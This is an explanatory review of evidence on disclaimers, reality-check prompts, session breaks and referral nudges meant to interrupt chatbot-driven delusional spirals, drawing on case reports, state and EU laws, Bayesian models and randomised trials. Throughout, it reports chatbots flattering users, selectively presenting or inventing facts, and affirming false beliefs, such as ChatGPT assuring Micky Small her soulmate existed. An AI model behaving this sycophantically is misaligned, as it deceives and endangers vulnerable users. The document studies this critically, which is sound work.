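# Do In-Conversation Interventions Interrupt Escalating Harmful Beliefs? The Evidence on Disclaimers, Reality Checks, Breaks and Referrals

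## The beliefs at issue and the four kinds of intervention

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT reply in fluent, personal language, and many carry details over from one conversation to the next. Since 2025, journalists and researchers have collected cases of people who talked with a chatbot for weeks and became convinced of something false. Companies and legislators have responded mostly with messages that appear during the conversation. Some remind users that the chatbot is a machine, some question what users believe, some suggest a break, and some refer users to human help.

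Micky Small's case is one of the better documented. CBS News reporters saw hundreds of pages of her chat logs. Small, a 54-year-old writer in Los Angeles, had used ChatGPT as a screenwriting tool for about a year and a half when, in April 2025, its replies turned to her past lives. According to CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, ChatGPT told her that she was at least 12,000 years old and would soon meet her soulmate, Aven. Small already believed in past lives, but she doubted the claims about Aven. When she told the chatbot so, it answered, "This person exists. In a body." She went to a beach at sunset to meet Aven, but nobody came. About a month later, on ChatGPT's recommendation, she tried again at a bookstore an hour and a half from her home. Again nobody came, and Small says her spiral ended at that moment. Her account includes no warning or pop-up.

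A delusional spiral is a run of conversations in which a user's confidence in a false belief keeps rising while the chatbot affirms it. *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), summarises a study in which Jared Moore and colleagues at the university read transcripts of 19 real conversations of this kind. Typically the user offers a grandiose, paranoid or imaginary idea, and the model affirms it, sometimes helps to develop it, and adds intimate reassurance, without the pushback a friend or therapist would give. The beliefs vary. Some users in the transcripts thought they had found a uniquely conscious chatbot, and Allan Brooks, a Canadian whom CBS News also interviewed, believed he had built a mathematical framework that could change the world.

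People often call such cases "AI psychosis", which, as CBS News points out, is not a medical term. Psychosis is a condition that clinicians diagnose from symptoms such as hallucinations, disorganised thinking and fixed false beliefs. "Delusional spiral" describes an interaction between a person and a chatbot, whether or not the person has a diagnosis. The difference matters for the evidence because a message that helps a doubting user like Small might do nothing for someone who is acutely ill.

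A spiral also differs from an ordinary error. Someone who accepts a wrong date from a chatbot holds a false belief, but nothing increases their confidence in it from day to day, and a correction usually settles the matter. A suicidal crisis is a danger to life that need not involve any false belief. It can overlap with a spiral, and one of the people in the Stanford transcripts died by suicide. But a spiral can also be happy, at least for a while. Small called hers "a magical world", and the messages that CBS News published contained no suicidal language for monitoring software to detect.

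A chatbot sustains a spiral largely through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and validate users whether or not they are right. This tendency comes partly from training. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told CBS News that developers had in effect trained models to be sycophantic because users come back to a product that agrees with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it noticeably more sycophantic. The company admitted that the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", and that OpenAI had not caught this before release.

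### Four designs

An identity disclaimer is a label or message telling the user that they are talking to an AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) offer a sample wording: "You are interacting with an AI system". Most users already know this. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, argued in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) that people who know they are using an AI still come to treat it as a human, and that a reminder interrupts the growing attachment. The disclaimer therefore relies on the belief weakening as the user trusts or loves the chatbot less. That connection is weaker when the belief is about something other than the chatbot. Small was waiting for a human woman, and "this is an AI" did not contradict that. A user who thinks the chatbot is a uniquely conscious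 AI may even read the label as confirmation.

Researchers have also tried two labels that are more specific. A sycophancy warning tells users that the chatbot may agree with them even when they are wrong. An intent disclosure states what the chatbot has been instructed to achieve and how. Neither California's first companion-chatbot law nor New York's notice rule requires either label.

A reality-check prompt asks the user to examine the belief or supplies evidence against it. (In gambling the same term means a pop-up that reports time or money spent.) It is the only one of the four designs that addresses the belief itself, and its form is the least settled. No law described below prescribes its wording, and OpenAI relies on the model's own replies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes teaching the default model to recognise distress and de-escalate.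 Gizmodo's *After a Deluge of Mental Health Concerns, ChatGPT Will Now Nudge Users* retells the case of a man who went to hospital twice with manic episodes after ChatGPT reinforced his theories. When his mother questioned the chatbot, it replied that it had failed by not "elevating reality-check messaging". That reply is generated text and not evidence of how the product works, but it does show the design's weakness, since the system that should deliver the check is the one that has been affirming the belief. ChatGPT also talked Small out of her own doubts about Aven.

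A session break is a suggested or enforced pause. On 4 August 2025, OpenAI began showing a small pop-up in long ChatGPT sessions. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) includes an image of the pop-up, which is headed "Just checking in" and reads, "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" The user can press "Keep chatting" or "This was helpful". OpenAI did not say how long a session has to last before the pop-up appears, only that it would keep tuning the timing.

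A pause could help the user by giving them time to sleep, talk to someone or cool off. It may also help the chatbot, since John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess hospital in Boston, suggested to CBS News that safety training may begin to fail when messages run into the thousands. But a pause does little for the chatbot if it keeps its memory of the conversation. Small blames her own spiral, and those of others she has met, on the change in April 2025 that let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations.

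A referral nudge points the user to a crisis line, a clinician or someone they know. California's law SB 243, printed in the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), describes it as a notification that refers the user to "a suicide hotline or crisis text line". The nudge relies on the user making contact and on a person then doing what the chatbot did not, so the message does not need to persuade the user of anything. OpenAI's version is broader than the statute's because the company wants ChatGPT to steer people towards friends and family as well as professionals.

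### Laws and products

The main rules differ in whom they protect and in how often a message has to appear.

| Rule or product | Who is covered | Identity disclaimer | Session break | Referral nudge | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | All users of AI companions | At the start (once a day is enough), then at least every three hours | None | On signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 5 November 2025 |
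| California, SB 243 | All users, with extra duties for known minors | If a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human; for known minors, at least every three hours | For known minors, a reminder at least every three hours | When the user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 1 January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Everyone, unless the AI is obvious | By the first interaction | None | None | 2 August 2026 |
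| California, Adam's Law | Under-18s | Repeated periodically in long interactions | By default, one hour a session and two hours a day | Crisis service; in imminent danger, a parent or a direct line to a helpline | 1 July 2027 |
| ChatGPT | All users | Not part of the August 2025 change | Pop-up in long sessions, no published interval | Hotlines, professionals, friends and family | Break pop-up: 4 August 2025 |

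New York's three-hour rule, a single sentence in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), applies to adults as well as children. Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* puts the maximum penalty at $15,000 a day. The governor's announcement, reprinted in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, lists the notice under the heading "Interrupt extended use". That heading overstates the rule, which requires a notice but allows the conversation to continue.

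Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, one prominent notice before the first interaction is enough in most cases. The Commission expects periodic reminders where users may be in distress or may grow dependent, as with AI companions. It also warns of "banner blindness", a form of habituation, which is the loss of a message's effect as people see it repeatedly. Providers have to decide how to balance the reminders against that risk. One passage comes close to requiring a reality check, but only for the false belief that the user is not talking to an AI. The system must disclose that it is an AI whenever the exchange suggests that the person is confused about this.

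California has already decided to replace part of its first law. Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the act, which is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. The act replaces the suggested session break with a limit that only a parent can change, and switches off memory between conversations by default, with some exceptions from the age of 16 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the act repeals the older duties towards minors, including the three-hour reminder, and takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its new duties start on 1 July. California's children therefore appear to have neither the reminder nor the time limits for the first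 half of 2027. Adults gain a break rule only if an operator chooses to apply the children's protections to everyone instead of determining ages.

Elsewhere, the disclaimer and the referral have become standard. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found both in all twelve state laws they compared. Nine of those laws take effect in 2027. Some states extend the crisis protocol to severe emotional crises, violence or eating disorders. The examples do not include delusion, so under most of these laws a user in Small's position could trigger only the reminder that ChatGPT is not human.

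A newer kind of rule regulates the chatbot's behaviour rather than the messages. New York enacted a ban on "unsafe" chatbot features for minors in October 2026, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists "flattery or sycophancy" among those features and sets a start date of 1 January 2027. Adam's Law similarly requires operators to take reasonable measures against excessive praise of children.

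### What counts as working

An intervention can succeed at four levels. The user may notice it, think differently of the chatbot (for instance, trust it less), hold the false belief less firmly, or behave differently, for example by closing the app, calling a doctor or not acting on the belief. Researchers measure how firmly someone holds a belief as conviction, a rating of certainty usually from 0 to 100.

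An intervention can succeed at one level without succeeding at the next. A person can read a disclaimer, agree with it and feel as attached as before. A person can also come to distrust the chatbot but keep the belief, because by then it rests on weeks of their own notes and on coincidences they have noticed. Some messages backfire through reactance, the resistance people feel when they think they are being pushed or controlled. A drop in conviction from 95 to 80 may not change behaviour, since 80 is still high enough to act on. Behaviour can also change while the belief stays the same, and a user who takes a suggested break may later return and pick up where they left off.

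Legal duties to measure stop near the bottom of this ladder and don't cover whether anyone's beliefs change. From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year, which is a count of messages sent. Adam's Law requires them to test every two years whether children and parents can find and use the safety features.

A before-and-after count will mislead because extreme convictions tend to soften somewhat with time. Comparing people who saw a break reminder with those who did not will also mislead, because the reminders by definition go to the heaviest users. Randomisation avoids both problems by letting chance decide who gets the message. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average, in illness and loneliness as well as age, so a later gap too large to be luck must come from the message. A randomised study of real users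 of a real product is called a field experiment. Most studies instead recruit participants, who rarely arrive with a belief they have spent months building.

Researchers often report the gap as an effect size, d, the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average). Suppose conviction averages 70 without a message and 65 with it, and the standard deviation is 25. Then d is 5/25, or 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that a randomly chosen person who got the message has about a 56% chance of being less convinced than a randomly chosen person who did not, where 50% would mean no effect. At 0.5 the chance is about 64%. It is useful to know the change in points as well, because the same five points would give a d of 0.5 if the standard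 deviation were 10, as might happen in a group of people who are all nearly certain.

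## What models of belief updating predict

Mathematical models of delusional spirals can be used to predict which of the four designs should lower conviction, and by roughly how much. Most start from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. Being 50% sure of a belief means odds of 1 to 1, and being 99% sure means odds of 99 to 1. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the belief is true divided by its probability if the belief is false.

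*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user and a chatbot discussing one yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps.

1. The user states a view, drawn at random from her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she voices that view in 70% of such rounds.
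2. The chatbot privately draws two facts that bear on the question.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply picks whatever will most raise the user's confidence in the view she has just stated, and may invent it.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The simulated chatbot has no preferred answer. A spiral develops because a user who leans one way expresses that view more often, receives more support for it and leans further.

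Chandra and colleagues started the user at 50% confidence in the false answer. Each fact had a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each rate of sycophancy, from 0 (never) to 1 (every reply), and counted a spiral as "catastrophic" if the user reached 99% confidence in the false answer. These values are arbitrary, but the pattern of results does not depend strongly on them.

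A naive user, who takes every reply to be impartial, almost never spirals with an impartial chatbot. The risk is already significantly higher when one reply in ten is sycophantic. When every reply is sycophantic, half of the users become certain of the falsehood, because no outside information reaches them and the view they happen to voice first decides the outcome. A comparison chatbot that invents facts at random, regardless of the user's view, also causes spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every rate. Sycophancy therefore adds a risk beyond that of false statements.

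### Factual chatbots and informed users

Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. One was to limit the chatbot to true facts while letting it choose which one to report. This lowered the risk but did not remove it. Under their parameters, when the user voices the false view, a randomly chosen fact supports her 40% of the time. A chatbot that can choose between two facts will have at least one that supports her 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6), so she can get more support than opposition even though everything she hears is true.

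The other remedy was an informed user, who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how often from the conversation. She is the ideal reader of a sycophancy warning, since she believes it and applies it correctly to every message. Her risk of spiraling is far lower than a naive user's. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, notes that the chart for informed users stops at 1.5%, while the chart for naive users stops at 60%. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, re-ran the model and found that, at a high rate of sycophancy, the spiral rate was about 45% for naive users and effectively zero for informed ones.

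Some risk remains, however, and is greatest at intermediate rates of sycophancy. When 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, informed users spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. From 60% upwards, the risk fell. A chatbot that flatters constantly agrees with the user even when she contradicts what she said a round earlier, so she soon learns to ignore it and her confidence stays near 50%. At very low rates, the honest replies lead her to the truth. At rates in between, she gets enough honest replies to keep trusting the chatbot and enough flattering ones to be misled. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements that put real chatbots at roughly 50% to 70%, around the point where the informed user's risk starts to fall.

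Even with the remedies combined, the risk was still significantly above the baseline when at least a fifth of replies were sycophantic. The factual chatbot also misled informed users more often than the one that invented facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selective truths are harder to detect than inventions.

Ville's inequality, a general result in probability theory, explains why the remaining risk is so small. A person who starts at even odds, updates correctly and has an accurate picture of how their source behaves has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever reaching 99 to 1 odds in favor of a falsehood. For the informed user, that limit applies to the average over all the rates of sycophancy she considers possible. The alarming figures are for the naive user, who calculates perfectly but is wrong about her source. Chandra and colleagues argue that small risks still matter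 when there are many users, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

More seriously, a warning may not turn anyone into the informed user. Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he lived in a false universe, both kept spiralling after they began to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them. In experiments that Chandra and colleagues cite, some people who noticed the flattery grew sceptical, while others welcomed it. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) offer a more hopeful model in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They found that AI advice brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together. In their model, users already discount the flattery they expect, and only an unusual amount misleads them.

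### A worked example

The arithmetic below uses the same probabilities but simplifies the model by assuming that every message supports the same false belief and that the user never changes her estimate of how often the chatbot flatters.

For a naive user, each confirming message multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If she starts at even odds, eleven messages raise them to about 86 to 1, and the twelfth raises them to 130 to 1, a probability above 99%.

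Now suppose that she assumes half of the messages are empty agreement, which would arrive whatever the truth. If her belief is true, the chance of a confirming message is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. If it is false, the chance is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Each message now multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and she needs 35 of them to pass 99%. Her suspicion has almost tripled the length of the journey without changing where it ends. (In the full model she would grow more suspicious on the way. Even if her belief were true, 35 agreements in a row would have a chance of only about 1 in 2,500 from a chatbot that was honest half the time.)

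A pause with no new evidence multiplies the odds by 1, so it leaves them where they were.

### An experiment with number sequences

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, then tests it on people. It treats sycophancy as a sampling problem. A Bayesian user who sees enough examples drawn from the world by an unbiased source converges on the truth. If a sycophantic source instead draws examples from what the user's hypothesis predicts, each user grows more certain of their initial hypothesis, while beliefs averaged over many users get no closer to the truth.

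In the experiment, 557 people recruited online tried to discover the rule behind sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated its likelihood from 0 to 100 and received a new sequence from a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Batista and Griffiths gave the chatbot different instructions for each of five groups.

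| Chatbot's instructions | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers, regardless of the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences that contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Praise the participant, with no rule for choosing sequences | 11.8% | Not given here |
| Sequences that confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Run the task, with no further instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

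The ordinary chatbot did about as much harm as the one instructed to confirm. The first row has the most useful result for reality-check prompts. Confidence fell by 57 points although seven in ten participants never found the rule, so contrary evidence can weaken a belief even when people don't discover the truth. Sequences chosen to contradict the guess had a weaker effect than random ones, which suggests that targeted rebuttal is not always the best form of evidence.

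Participants had held these beliefs for only a few minutes and had no stake in them. In the random-sequence group, 16% gave no final rating, compared with 2% of the group that saw confirming sequences. This difference in dropout could have distorted the size of the 57-point fall but is very unlikely to have changed its direction.

### When evidence is only part of the loop

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, describe a feedback loop driven by more than evidence. The title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share and reinforce one delusion. In the paper's account, the chatbot validates an idea, the user becomes more convinced, and the user's next messages express the stronger belief, which shapes later replies. The user also grows more attached to the chatbot and becomes less able to tell when to doubt it. Socially anxious users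 might come to prefer the chatbot to other people, which would leave them fewer chances to test the belief against reality. The researchers also consider people who are already isolated or prone to psychosis to be at greater risk.

There is little direct evidence for the loop. Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a worker left out of a team lunch and another copy played the chatbot. Paranoia on each side predicted paranoia in the other side's next message. Both sides were language models following assigned personas, so the result shows that such models pick up each other's tone but doesn't show how a person would respond. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

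Real conversations offer somewhat better support. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) fitted a statistical model to more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A model in which each side influences the other fitted much better than one in which the chatbot only echoes the user. The strongest influence, though, was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones, and on average it roughly tripled the odds that a reply would endorse a delusion. The study shows what tends to follow what but doesn't prove cause, and it covers only people who had come to harm.

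*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) adds a tipping point. In its model, H is the logarithm of the odds the user gives the false belief, so H = 0 means 50% confidence. In the simplest case, H changes according to dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H. The first term is feedback from the chatbot. Its strength, a, is the degree to which the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by the user's taste for flattery. The second term is ordinary doubt, which pulls the belief back towards 50% at a rate set by r. When a is below 2r, the belief returns to 50%. When a is above 2r, even a very slight leaning towards the belief grows until it settles at a high level and sustains itself.

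In a model with a tipping point, an intervention that weakens the feedback does little unless the feedback falls to the threshold or below. If r = 0.5, the threshold is a = 1, and with a = 2 the belief settles at about 90%. Cutting the feedback by a quarter lowers the belief only to about 84%, but halving the feedback eventually returns it to 50%. No one has measured a or r in real users, so the example illustrates the predicted pattern but not how large the effect would be.

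### What each design should do

After 12 confirming messages, the naive user in the worked example is 99.2% confident in her belief. From that starting point, Bayes' rule gives the following results.

| What happens next | Conviction afterwards |
|---|---|
| Identity disclaimer | 99.2% |
| Session break in which she learns nothing new | 99.2% |
| Sycophancy warning that she applies only to later messages | 99.2% |
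| Sycophancy warning that she applies to all 12 earlier messages, discounting half as empty | 83% |
| Reality check with one contrary fact, as strong as one of the chatbot's messages | 98.9% |
| Reality check with 12 such facts | 50% |

An identity disclaimer has no effect in this model because "this is an AI" is equally likely to appear whether or not the user's belief is true. In the feedback-loop account, a disclaimer could work indirectly by weakening the user's attachment to the chatbot, as Alex Bores proposed. Even that is doubtful, because a user can accept that the chatbot is a machine and still think it intelligent, and Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted belief change better than seeing it as conscious.

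A warning about sycophancy slows the escalation of a user's harmful belief if it appears at the start. After weeks of conversation, it helps only if the user reconsiders what they have already accepted, which is a lot to expect from a pop-up.

A reality-check prompt should work in proportion to the evidence it contains. "Are you sure?" contains none, although it might lead the user to recall her own doubts. The effect of one modest counter-argument is lost the next time the chatbot agrees with the user. Ghosh and colleagues find that past the tipping point, only strong and authentic outside evidence reverses the belief, and a sycophantic chatbot that selects its own sources is poorly suited to supply it. Mehta and colleagues' results suggest directing the check at the chatbot as well, so that its next replies stop building on its earlier ones.

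The models disagree about session breaks. Under Bayes' rule, a break doesn't change the user's belief unless the user learns something during it. In Ghosh and colleagues' equation, doubt continues to lower conviction while the chatbot is silent, but if any leaning remains when the user returns to the same chatbot, it grows back to its old level. The model assumes this decline, and it is not a finding. Mehta and colleagues' estimates can't resolve the disagreement because their model measures how influence fades over messages, not hours. Their model does imply that when the user returns to the same thread, the chatbot's earlier messages resume influencing its later ones. A break should therefore do more if the user returns to a new conversation and the chatbot has no memory of the old one.

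The table gives no fixed value for a referral nudge because its effect depends on what the other person says. A referral can help by bringing in evidence that the chatbot did not select. In the model in *Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026), a few well-connected people who learn the truth pull a whole social network out of a false belief. However, the model assumes that these "teachers" ignore everyone else's opinion, so nobody can change their minds. Konigsberg instead assumes a listener who takes the user at her word, and finds that the listener's beliefs shift by about 10% after ten rounds with someone who has just been talking to a fully sycophantic chatbot. Both results favour referring users to someone with independent knowledge rather than someone who will simply listen.

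### What the models leave out

None of these models has a term for sleep, and none represents mood directly, so a break that lets a manic user sleep might help for reasons the models leave out. Motive is also mostly missing. Dohnány and colleagues discuss reasoning towards comforting conclusions, and Ghosh and colleagues represent it with a single number for how much the user likes flattery, but the user in Chandra's model gains nothing from being right. Micky Small stood to lose a soulmate. For someone like her, the same contrary fact may count for less, or may provoke reactance, which Bayes' rule does not allow for.

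The models also leave out other people, except for two that add a social network or a listener. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not include withdrawal from friends or excessive time with the chatbot.

Reducing the belief to a yes-or-no question is another simplification. In the model, a contrary fact must count against the belief, but a real user can change the belief to fit the fact. Small, for example, still went to the bookstore after nobody had met her at the beach.

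## Experiments with labels and warnings shown to chatbot users

In Chandra and colleagues' model, the user who resists a sycophantic chatbot believes the warning and applies it to every message. Several research teams have randomly assigned real people to see a label, a warning or nothing, then measured what they thought afterwards. The results differ a good deal depending on whether the chatbot agreed with its users or argued against them.

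### Warnings above a flattering chatbot

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) recruited people online who had been through a dispute, such as one about excluding someone, in which it was unclear who was right. Each participant discussed their own conflict for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". The analysis covers 2,610 people.

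The four groups differed only in the banner that stayed above the chat. One group had no banner. Another saw an identity disclaimer, "This chatbot is AI, not human". The third saw a sycophancy warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and said how much they thought they had been in the right. They also said whether they should apologise, make things better or change something about themselves. The researchers combined these answers into a measure of willingness to repair the conflict. The table gives effect sizes (d) compared with no banner.

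| Outcome | Identity disclaimer | Sycophancy warning | Warning plus harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | Under 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | Under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Under 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling understood, validated and cared for | Under 0.08 either way | 0.07 or less either way | 0.07 or less either way |
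| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The identity disclaimer had no detectable effect on any measure. Both sycophancy warnings somewhat lowered trust in the chatbot, its perceived objectivity and the wish to return to it. These differences are statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. The warnings did not reliably change how people judged their own conduct, as none of the differences in the last three rows is significant.

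The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests, because the warnings also had only small effects on people's opinions of the chatbot. The longer warning lowered perceived objectivity and the belief of being in the right by similar amounts, 0.11 and 0.09, though only the first effect is significant. Before the trial, the researchers set 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter to them. For the belief of being in the right, the 95% confidence intervals (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20 for the two warnings, so the warnings may have had a small benefit but not a large one. If the true effect is 0.09, a person who saw the longer warning has about a 53% chance of feeling less in the right than a person who saw no banner.

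The trial also had no group that talked to a more neutral chatbot, and it measured judgement only after the conversation. It therefore cannot show how much the chatbot influenced participants, or how much of that influence a warning could have removed. For evidence of such influence, Ibrahim and colleagues rely on earlier experiments in which sycophantic chatbots made people less willing to repair a conflict.

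The paper offers three possible explanations for the result. First, flattery may work more through users' feelings than through their assessment of the chatbot. The study's data fit this, since participants who saw a warning felt just as understood and cared for as those who didn't, and other research has found that flattery can influence people who know it is insincere. Second, people may not think a general warning applies to them. Psychologists call this the third-person effect, in which people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects themselves. Third, a label may make users feel that they understand the system, which could lead them to rely on it more.

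The trial did not test any of these explanations, and they call for different remedies. A more personal warning might overcome the third-person effect. But if users are influenced because they feel understood, better wording will achieve little and the chatbot's replies have to change. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models could include several perspectives, or ask questions before validating the user's account.

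Ibrahim and colleagues also report that in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026), by Marvel and Ju, warning labels did not reduce a sycophantic chatbot's capacity to make people overconfident in political discussions. This second negative result matters for delusional spirals because overconfidence is closer to conviction than anything in the trial about personal conflicts.

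### Telling users what the chatbot is trying to do

Disclosing a chatbot's intent has worked much better, though in a different setting. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a trial with 1,500 UK adults, run in the week before the EU's disclosure rule took effect. Participants rated their support for one of 60 policies before and after exchanging two to six turns with a chatbot that argued for it. The researchers introduced the chatbot as outreach from a campaign and instructed it to persuade with facts and evidence without revealing its goal.

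A control group saw no label. A second group saw an "AI-generated" label on a card before the chat and on a banner throughout. A third group saw the same label, but its card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no label, by 13.1 with the AI label and by 6.3 with the intent disclosure (effect size 0.25). For the AI label, the researchers could rule out any effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

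The AI label gave people almost no new information. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% to 99% said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the unlabelled group wrongly remembered seeing a label. People did notice the real one, since 98% of those who saw only the AI label recalled it.

The intent disclosure did tell participants something new. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain its effect by persuasion knowledge, the theory that people resist persuasion once they recognise the attempt and its tactics. Participants who read the instructions were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them (d = 0.49). They also argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They were not significantly angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages than the control group, so they had not stopped engaging. These results fit the theory but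 do not prove it, because the researchers asked about these reactions only after measuring attitudes. The trial also can't separate the effect of revealing the chatbot's goal from that of revealing the order to hide it, which may have alarmed people more.

A less specific warning can also work. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before a political conversation, some participants read that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warnings cut the change in attitudes by 48%, or about two points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, also telling one group which position the chatbot would argue for made no significant difference, but the experiment, with 1,216 people in three groups, was too small to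 rule out a difference of a few points.

These warnings roughly halved a chatbot's influence, but the sycophancy warning barely changed it. The direction in which the chatbot was pushing probably explains more of this difference than the wording of the warnings does. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot argued against the participant's initial view, except for people near the middle of the scale, who were assigned a direction at random. Participants who took the warning seriously could resist by keeping the opinion they already had, whereas resisting a sycophantic chatbot means doubting one's own opinion. This is an inference, since the trials also differed in topic and in how they measured influence, and none of them varied only the direction.

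### Intent disclosure without a campaign

In a delusional spiral, a chatbot's sycophancy comes largely from training, and the chatbot is usually not promoting a campaign's position or one of its own. A notice quoting its instructions might therefore not mention flattery. An honest disclosure would have to read something like "The company trained this chatbot partly on what users liked, and users tend to like agreement." That is close to the sycophancy warning that Ibrahim and colleagues tested with little success.

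But their banner could have been stronger. It said that the chatbot "may" agree with the user, although the researchers had instructed it to take the user's side. A banner quoting that instruction would have been a true intent disclosure for a sycophantic chatbot, but none of these trials included one.

Two findings give some reason to expect that disclosure could transfer. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that their disclosure's effect depended on how much people supported the policy beforehand, so it may also work on people who aren't opponents. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an intervention without any campaign, in which researchers told people about values that an AI might have. According to the title, this made people rely on the AI less for writing, which is very different from giving up a belief.

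The main difficulty is that someone in a spiral often sees the belief as their own discovery. A notice about the chatbot's aims would not have shown Allan Brooks whether his mathematics was wrong. Users may also miss the flattery that the notice describes. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) cites Bo et al. (2025) for the finding that novices solving problems with sycophantic chatbots relied more on incorrect advice, often without recognising the problem.

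A disclosure also depends on the company knowing and reporting how its chatbot behaves. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recommend making such disclosures binding and open to audit. Even an honest company can misjudge how its chatbot behaves, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

### When a warning protects a false belief

A warning can make a chatbot less persuasive even when its advice is good. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, tried to correct the misconception over three rounds. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning also included a picture of OpenAI's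 Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

The strongest message made the correction 28% less effective. Among participants who saw no message, 34% completely reversed their view, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest one. The warned participants also wrote more and argued more with the chatbot. This is the same kind of resistance that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr observed, but here it helped people keep a false belief.

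A user in a spiral could react in the same way if a safety update led the chatbot to start disagreeing. A sycophancy warning should carry less of this risk than a warning about political bias, because a user who understood that the chatbot agrees too readily would give its disagreement extra weight. The trials so far have not checked whether real users reason like this.

### Lessons in AI literacy

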